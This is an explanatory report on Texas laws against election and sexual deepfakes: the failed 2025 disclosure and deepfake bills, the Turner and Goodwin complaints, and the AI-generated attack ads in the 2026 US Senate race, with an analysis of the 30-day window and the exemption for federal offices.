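Senator Nathan Johnson, a Dallas Democrat, carried the Senate companion with Lois Kolkhorst, a Republican. In his statement of intent, included in the Texas Legislature's analysis, Johnson argued that doctored images could now mislead voters as videos did. The version the Senate passed, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 893*, also covered cloned voices and extended the satire exception to video and audio. It applied to anyone who "causes to be created" a deepfake, which would have settled whether a candidate who orders a fake from a freelancer commits the offence. The person depicted could have asked a court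 to stop further violations. Like SB 751, the bill did not cover people who only share a fake.

The Senate passed SB 893 on 24 March 2025, and the House referred it to the Elections Committee on 9 April. FastDemocracy's *SB 893* (2025) lists no later action.

### The fight over disclosure

Phelan, by then a former speaker, wrote HB 366, which would instead have allowed altered media in political advertising as long as the advertiser disclosed it. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 366* applied this requirement to any image or recording of a candidate's or officeholder's "appearance, speech, or conduct that did not occur in reality", except for superficial edits. The Texas Ethics Commission, which administers the state's campaign finance rules, would have chosen the disclosure's size, font and colour. Leaving out the disclosure would have been a Class A misdemeanor, the same grade as the 2019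 offence.

The bill exempted internet services, broadcasters and billboard owners that carried other people's advertisements. A House committee had added those exemptions and a requirement of intent to influence an election, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis. The bill did not require intent to deceive and had no exception for satire.

The Texas Tribune's *With AI on the rise, Texas House passes bill requiring more transparency* (2025) described the duty as falling on officeholders, candidates and committees that spent more than $100 on political advertising. The bill's text was broader. It listed anyone who spent more than $100 separately from politicians and committees, so it could have applied to a private citizen who paid to boost posts.

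Phelan's best argument was that fakes also make voters doubt true things. Donald Trump really had endorsed Phelan's primary opponent, but constituents told Phelan they did not believe it. Phelan compared the disclosure HB 366 would have required to the "political ad paid for by" line that ads already carry. The comparison has some legal support, since the Supreme Court upheld disclaimer rules in *Citizens United*. But a "paid for by" line identifies the speaker, while HB 366 would have made speakers comment on their own message, which is harder to justify when the message is a joke.

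The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, made that objection in *Don’t let Texas criminalize free political speech in the name of AI* (2025). It argued that a goofy picture giving an opponent a giant cartoon head would need a legal warning, even though it would mislead nobody. The bill's text supports this reading. Mendez had already blocked most of California's AB 2839, which also required labels on satire.

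FIRE's case against SB 893 was weaker. FIRE complained that the bill never defined "deceptive" and would make people add a warning label before sharing an image. But the label was only one defence, the bill excluded satire that a reasonable viewer would recognise, and people who shared an image they had not created committed no offence. FIRE's stronger objection was that Texas already has laws against defamation and fraud, though cases under those laws would rarely be decided before polling day.

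FIRE criticized HB 556 and Senator Royce West's SB 228 in an earlier analysis, *Texas legislators file unconstitutional bills to prohibit use of AI in election*. SB 228 targeted realistic but false AI depictions of politicians in advertising. FIRE's main example was Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress with a degenerative brain disease who addressed the US House in an AI-generated version of her voice. FIRE thought HB 556 could criminalize a campaign advertisement that used such a voice. That seems unlikely if the candidate is open about the voice, since the bill required an intent to deceive. SB 228 made no progress after 3 February 2025, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2025).

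Phelan told a committee in March that HB 366 had nothing to do with social media, saying, "If you like your memes, you can keep your memes." But *Dade Phelan Doubles Down on Meme Regulation Bill Despite First Amendment Concerns*, published by the conservative site Texas Scorecard, reported that James Tinley, the Ethics Commission's general counsel, then testified that the bill could apply to some social media posts. Cates, who supported the bill, opposed a satire exception because people would exploit it, and preferred to leave the question to the courts. The Texas Public Policy Foundation also supported the bill but asked for a satire exception and for civil penalties instead of criminal ones, which would have answered much of FIRE's complaint.

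On the House floor, Representative Shelley Luther asked whether someone could go to jail for a year over a cartoon. Phelan did not dispute this and replied, "All you have to do is disclose it", according to Texas Scorecard's *2025 The Year Texas Lawmakers Tried to Criminalize Political Memes* (2025). Representative Mitch Little pointed out that the $100 could have been spent on something unrelated to the meme, The Dallas Express reported.

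The House passed HB 366 by 102–40 on 30 April. The opposition was partly factional. Downey (2025) reported in *The Blast* that 39 of the 52 Republicans who had backed David Cook in that year's contest for speaker voted against the bill. Others disliked its substance, including Gary Gates, who usually sided with the leadership but objected to the criminal penalty.

According to the actions listed by LegiPlex (2025), the Senate received the bill the same day and never referred it to a committee. The bill had died by 2 June (BillTrack50's *TX HB366*, 2025).

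The House passed HB 366, which would have required disclosure, and the Senate passed SB 893, which would have widened a crime without requiring disclosure. Each bill died in the other chamber. Downey and the Tribune both described the bills as similar, but only the House voted for a disclosure requirement.

### Why the sexual deepfake bills passed

Sexual deepfake laws can be limited by consent, while election deepfake laws lack such a limit. A court can consider whether the person in the image agreed to it, without having to decide whether the image misled the public or mattered to a vote. Reason Foundation's *Texas amends non-consensual sexual deepfake law to include images* argues that sexual deepfake laws build on existing bans on revenge pornography, and that courts have given less protection to explicit material made without consent.

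Section 21.165 has no satire exception, and a label is no defence. A realistic AI video of a naked governor, made as satire and clearly labelled, therefore appears to violate the section at any time of year. A court could find the section much harder to uphold in that case than in one about a classmate or a former partner.

The difference in legal risk does not fully explain what happened in 2025. SB 441 was also contentious in the House, which approved the final version 90–33. That was 73% of those voting yes or no, compared with 72% for HB 366. The Senate passed SB 893 unanimously. The election bills each passed one chamber and failed because the other never took them up.

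HB 366 most likely died because of Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the Senate and controls which committee receives a bill. Patrick had openly opposed Phelan, and The Dallas Morning News wrote in an editorial that Patrick killed the bill. It is less clear why the House Elections Committee did nothing with SB 893.

Later in 2025, Leigh Wambsganss, a state Senate candidate whom Patrick supported, said that a website had doctored a photograph to show her wearing an upside-down cross. Patrick condemned "evil campaign tactics" and blamed a rival candidate, whose consultant denied any involvement. The newspaper could not verify that the site had ever shown the picture. Even if it had, the 2019 offence would not have applied, because that offence covers only videos.

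## Enforcement from 2019 to the 2026 election

No report has emerged of a prosecutor charging anyone with the 2019 offence. A small case in a county court might have gone unnoticed, but a charge over a deepfake of a well-known Texas politician would almost certainly have made the news. Collin County did charge John Morgan Stafford under another part of the same section, the true source provision. For the deepfake offence, the record consists of complaints by candidates. The two best documented come from the 2019 Houston mayoral race and the 2026 race for lieutenant governor.

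### Who can bring a case

Anyone can complain to the police or a sheriff, but a local prosecutor decides whether to bring a charge. In Houston, the Harris County district attorney makes that decision. In Travis County, which includes Austin, a separate county attorney handles misdemeanors.

The attorney general has limited power to enforce SB 751. In *State v. Stephens* (2021), the Court of Criminal Appeals held that the attorney general could not prosecute election crimes without an invitation from a local prosecutor. Ken Paxton, who held the office in 2026, would also have had a conflict of interest, because he was running for the US Senate and his campaign made several of the AI videos described below.

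The deepfake offence is in Title 15 of the Election Code. The Texas Ethics Commission can fine people who break that title's campaign rules and can refer cases to prosecutors, but it cannot jail anyone. News coverage of the two complaints does not mention anyone contacting the commission.

The Hood County sheriff's office arrested an activist named Krottinger over a satirical meme about a school board election. Sheriff Deeds said in a statement printed by The Dallas Express that the case began with a private citizen's sworn complaint. In *Krottinger v. Deeds* (2026), Krottinger alleges that the sheriff was the "driving force" and coordinated the prosecution with the district attorney. The county later dropped the prosecution. The case did not involve SB 751, but it shows that local officials are sometimes willing to act on political satire, which suggests that reluctance alone does not explain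 the lack of deepfake charges.

### The Turner complaint

In October 2019, weeks after the law took effect, Houston's mayor, Sylvester Turner, accused Tony Buzbee, a lawyer running against him for re-election, of breaking it. Buzbee's advertisement attacked Turner over Marvin Agumagu, a city intern with a $95,000 salary. It showed photographs of Turner and Agumagu and what looked like a text message between them. Turner said that Buzbee had faked the message and doctored the photographs, and that the district attorney should "open a criminal investigation immediately", according to KPRC 2's *Mayor Turner calls for criminal investigation of Tony Buzbee*.

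Buzbee called the accusation "pure silliness" in an interview for FOX 26 Houston's *Mayor Turner calls for criminal investigation of Tony Buzbee’s attack ad*. He admitted that "the ad people" had created the message graphic but said it illustrated a real text. He said Turner's phone records showed a text to Agumagu at 10:59 on a Sunday night in January 2018. Buzbee refused to withdraw the ad, welcomed an investigation and asked the governor and attorney general to investigate Turner instead.

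The complaint did not fit the statute well, because the statute covers only invented actions. If Turner did text Agumagu, the ad invented the look of the message but not the act of sending it. Turner's spokesperson also complained that someone had widened the mayor's nose in a photograph, but that edit would not depict an invented action. The complaint would have been stronger if the ad had combined separate photographs to invent a meeting, but neither report describes that.

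Turner's campaign had hired Lone Star Forensic Group to examine the ad, but the firm's chief executive, Eric Devlin, a former prosecutor, told KPRC 2 that the graphic was an artistic version of a text that existed. "I am not aware of law that has been broken," Devlin said.

No report of an investigation or charge followed. Turner won the runoff that December. Texas prosecutors generally have two years to bring a misdemeanor charge, so the deadline for this one passed in 2021.

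### The Goodwin complaint

Vikki Goodwin, a Democratic state representative running for lieutenant governor, had a stronger case on the content but a weaker one on the date. The campaign of the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick, posted two AI-generated videos of her on X, and she filed a complaint with the Travis County Sheriff's Office on 19 September 2026.

*Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* (Leggio, 2026) quotes a sworn affidavit in which Goodwin stated that she "did not personally do or say the things depicted". She accused Patrick of posting the video to deceive Texans, harm a candidate or sway the election. The "or" is a mistake, because the statute requires an intent to deceive as well as one of the other two aims. The affidavit accuses Patrick only of posting the video, but the offence requires the same person to create it too, so a prosecutor would have to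 show what part he played in making it.

Leggio does not describe the two videos. One may have been a football-themed ad that Patrick released over the Labor Day weekend (5–7 September). In the ad, according to San Antonio Current, a fake Goodwin at a University of Texas game proposes a brisket tax, a happiness tax and a "nostalgia surcharge", and complains that the crowd should chant "taxes" instead of "Texas". Fake versions of two other Democrats appear at other universities' games. Priest (2026), in *Texas college football brands used in Dan Patrick’s AI campaign ad*, separately asked whether the campaign had permission to use three universities' trademarks.

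Patrick's spokesman, Allen Blakemore, said the videos were "an obvious parody produced to entertain" and that the campaign had not published or distributed them within 30 days of the election. Goodwin's communications director, Sophia Mirto, said the posts came down on 20 September, the day after the complaint, and that this looked like "an admission of guilt". The removal could equally have been caution, since a campaign that believed the 30-day window had not yet opened would have good reason to take the videos down before it did.

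#### When the window opened

Goodwin filed 45 days before the 3 November election. The 30-day window, counted back from election day, opened on 4 October, when the videos had been gone for two weeks. But in-person early voting began on 19 October, 30 days after she filed. She argued that the early voting date brought the videos inside the window, and pointed out that voters would soon receive mail ballots.

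Her reading makes some sense. The window is meant to cover the period when a lie can reach voters and a correction may not, and for someone who votes on 19 October, that period ends that day. A fake could be released legally 35 days before election day and circulate for more than two weeks before early voting began.

The text supports Patrick's position, however. The enrolled bill refers to "an election" and does not mention early voting, which Texas already had when it passed the law. The Election Code sets the early voting period by counting back from election day, so it treats early voting as coming before that day. Mail ballots are an even weaker starting point, because they do not reach every voter on the same date. Courts also tend to resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

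Johnson's 2023 bill, *S.B. No. 1044*, would have avoided the dispute. It would have replaced the 30 days with a period beginning 90 days before an election, which would have covered Patrick's videos under either reading.

#### Whether a video left online counts

Even on Goodwin's reading, the window opened only on the day she complained. Patrick's campaign had posted the football ad about two weeks earlier, so if it was one of the two videos, she would also need to show that leaving it online counted as publishing or distributing it.

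The closest comparison for "published" is libel law, where courts generally treat a web page as published once, when it first goes up. "Distributed" gives a prosecutor a more promising argument, because a site delivers the video again each time someone watches it. But the defendant must have *caused* the distribution within the window, and it is hard to argue that someone who does nothing in that period has caused any new distribution. By contrast, a campaign that is still buying airtime for an ad in the final month is causing distribution then, whenever it made the ad. Patrick's videos were posts on X, so the "distributed" argument is difficult for Goodwin, and it does not help her at all if the window opened on 4 October.

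Apart from timing, the case would probably depend on whether the maker intended to deceive. Blakemore argued that "no reasonable person" could take the videos seriously. Under the statute, the maker's intent matters, not what a reasonable viewer would believe. But few viewers would have believed that Goodwin wanted to tax nostalgia, and such an absurd script is good evidence that the maker did not intend to deceive.

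Neither a charge nor a decision by the sheriff has been reported since. Prosecutors have until September 2028 to file charges under the two-year statute of limitations, but doubts about the law's constitutionality give them another reason not to pursue the complaint.

### The AI ads in the 2026 Senate race

The US Senate race produced many more deepfakes than the contest for lieutenant governor. Cornyn, the incumbent, faced Paxton and Representative Wesley Hunt in the Republican primary on 3 March, then lost to Paxton in a runoff on 26 May. State Representative James Talarico beat Representative Jasmine Crockett for the Democratic nomination. Ad spending in the race had passed $500 million by late October, according to *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* (Shamy, 2026).

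The law's 30-day windows before each election opened on 1 February for the primary, 26 April for the runoff and 4 October for the general election. The table lists the main ads by release date, and the last column shows the number of days from release to the next vote in which the person shown was a candidate.

| Released in 2026 | Sponsor | What the ad showed | AI label | Days before the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
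| Mid-January | Paxton | Cornyn dancing with Crockett | Small text at the end | More than 40 |
| 21 January | Cornyn | Hunt as a "show dog", holding a Pomeranian | None | 41 |
| 8 February | Crockett | Crockett in a huge crowd, apparently AI-generated | None reported | 23 |
| 11 March | National Republican Senatorial Committee | Talarico reading his old posts | Faint, for almost the whole ad | 237 |
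| By 21 March | Cornyn | An animated Paxton in a "Love Shack" parody | None reported | More than 60 |
| 7 April | Paxton | Cornyn on a beach, missing Senate business | None reported | 49 |
| About 10 June | Citizens for Sanity | Talarico singing in a dress, among other scenes | None reported | About 146 |
| Early September | Paxton | Talarico reading invented Bible passages | None reported | More than 50 |

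Crockett's ad is the only one in the table that came out inside a window. It would be an unusual ad to prosecute because she was promoting herself. The Texas Tribune (2026) based its finding about the crowd on Google's Gemini and on blurred faces and outlines, and warned that it could not be certain. Her campaign praised the "real craft" in the ad but did not say whether it had used AI. If the crowd was fake, a prosecutor could argue that the ad showed Crockett at a rally that never happened and that she hoped to win votes by deceiving people about her support. A defendant could answer that the crowd was a visual flourish at the end of the ad, and that showing her among supporters does not amount to fabricating an action.

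The Tribune also found a fake in a state legislative race. Kat Wall, a Republican challenger, published a video with AI versions of her opponent, Representative Angelia Orr, and of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. A narrator disclosed the use of AI only at the end.

The committee's ad about Talarico comes closest to the kind of realistic fake that Hughes had warned about in 2019. For most of its 85 seconds, an artificial Talarico speaks to the camera. Dale's *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* quotes an email from Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, calling it "hyper-realistic". Farid did not notice the label on first viewing. A source familiar with the committee's thinking defended the ad by saying that the posts were Talarico's real words, but the fake Talarico also praises them with lines such as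 "oh, this one is so touching", and Dale found no evidence that he ever said these. *Chatbots, Deepfakes, And Super PACs* (2026), in The Dallas Express, reports that Seth Chandler, a law professor at the University of Houston, thought the ad was lawful because it did not falsify Talarico's posts. That defence does not cover the added lines, but a label that stays on screen for more than a minute would make an intent to deceive hard to prove.

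Other ads were plainly comic. *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns* (Caldwell, 2026) described Cornyn's "Love Shack" video as an animated likeness of Paxton, which few viewers could mistake for footage. The ads from Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, mixed mockery with false claims about policy. In one, a lifelike imitation of Talarico sings about "changing the gender of all your offspring", although he had said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that the group's ads got about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. The ads appeared almost five months before the election, so the law's window did not cover them. A year earlier, Talarico had tried to remove that time limit in the Texas Legislature.

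The statute does not say that the nearby election must be the one the maker hopes to influence. Read completely literally, with the 30-day window running after an election as well as before it, the law would cover more of these ads. The committee released its ad eight days after the primary, Citizens for Sanity began its campaign about two weeks after the runoff, and both wanted to injure a candidate. Nobody appears to have made this argument, and a court would probably reject it because the window would then open around every local election in the state.

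#### The final month

AI-generated attacks on Talarico were still circulating in October. On 19 October, Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, listed "defaced Bibles" among the images in AI ads. On 27 October, Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, described an ad Talarico made in response, in which he walks past television sets playing Republican attacks. Another of his ads included the line "Made by humans, not AI."

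Paxton's campaign had released its Bible ad in September, but if it paid to run the ad after 4 October, it distributed the ad inside the window. These reports strongly suggest that AI ads ran inside the window, but they do not establish this for any particular ad because they do not say when each one aired.

KWBU's *Texans grapple with AI campaign ads, and what they say about candidates* (2026) described deepfakes and AI political ads as legal in Texas except in the last 30 days before an election. That overstates the ban, which even during that period applies only to videos made with intent to deceive.

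### Whether the law covers federal races

Several reports gave a simpler reason why the Senate ads were legal, saying that the law covers state races but not federal ones. The claim appears in a Houston Chronicle newsletter by Isaac Yu, reposted in Eraldo's *Thank You for Your Donation* (2026), and in reports by the Dallas Express and Digital Watch (*Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law*). None of them cites a provision. Dale and Tuquero, writing about the same Senate race, mention the 30-day limit but no federal exemption.

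The two subsections that SB 751 added do not support the claim. They refer to "a candidate" and "an election" without limiting either to state office, and Texas runs the elections for its US senators.

The likeliest basis for an exemption is section 251.006, a general provision of Title 15 headed "Federal office excluded", which takes candidates for federal office out of the title. Paxton and Cornyn could rely on it for their own ads. Whether it protects the National Republican Senatorial Committee or Citizens for Sanity is less clear, because they are not candidates. A court might extend it to them, since it would be strange to let Paxton publish a fake but punish his allies for publishing the same one. A prosecutor could reply that the exclusion exists to spare federal candidates from Texas's campaign finance rules, and that outside groups don't need it.

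A defendant has a second, weaker defence under federal law. The Federal Election Campaign Act overrides state law on elections to federal office, and its wording is broad enough to cover almost any state election rule. But the Federal Election Commission's regulations apply it mainly to rules on registering committees and on reporting or limiting donations and spending. They leave states free to punish voting fraud and similar offences. A ban on fabricated video does not regulate campaign money, though a defendant would argue that a deceptive ad is not voting fraud either. Texas's failed disclosure bill would have been more vulnerable, because federal law already regulates campaign disclaimers.

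The claim is therefore probably right about ads by the Senate candidates but uncertain about ads by outside groups. It does not apply to Goodwin's complaint, because lieutenant governor is a state office.
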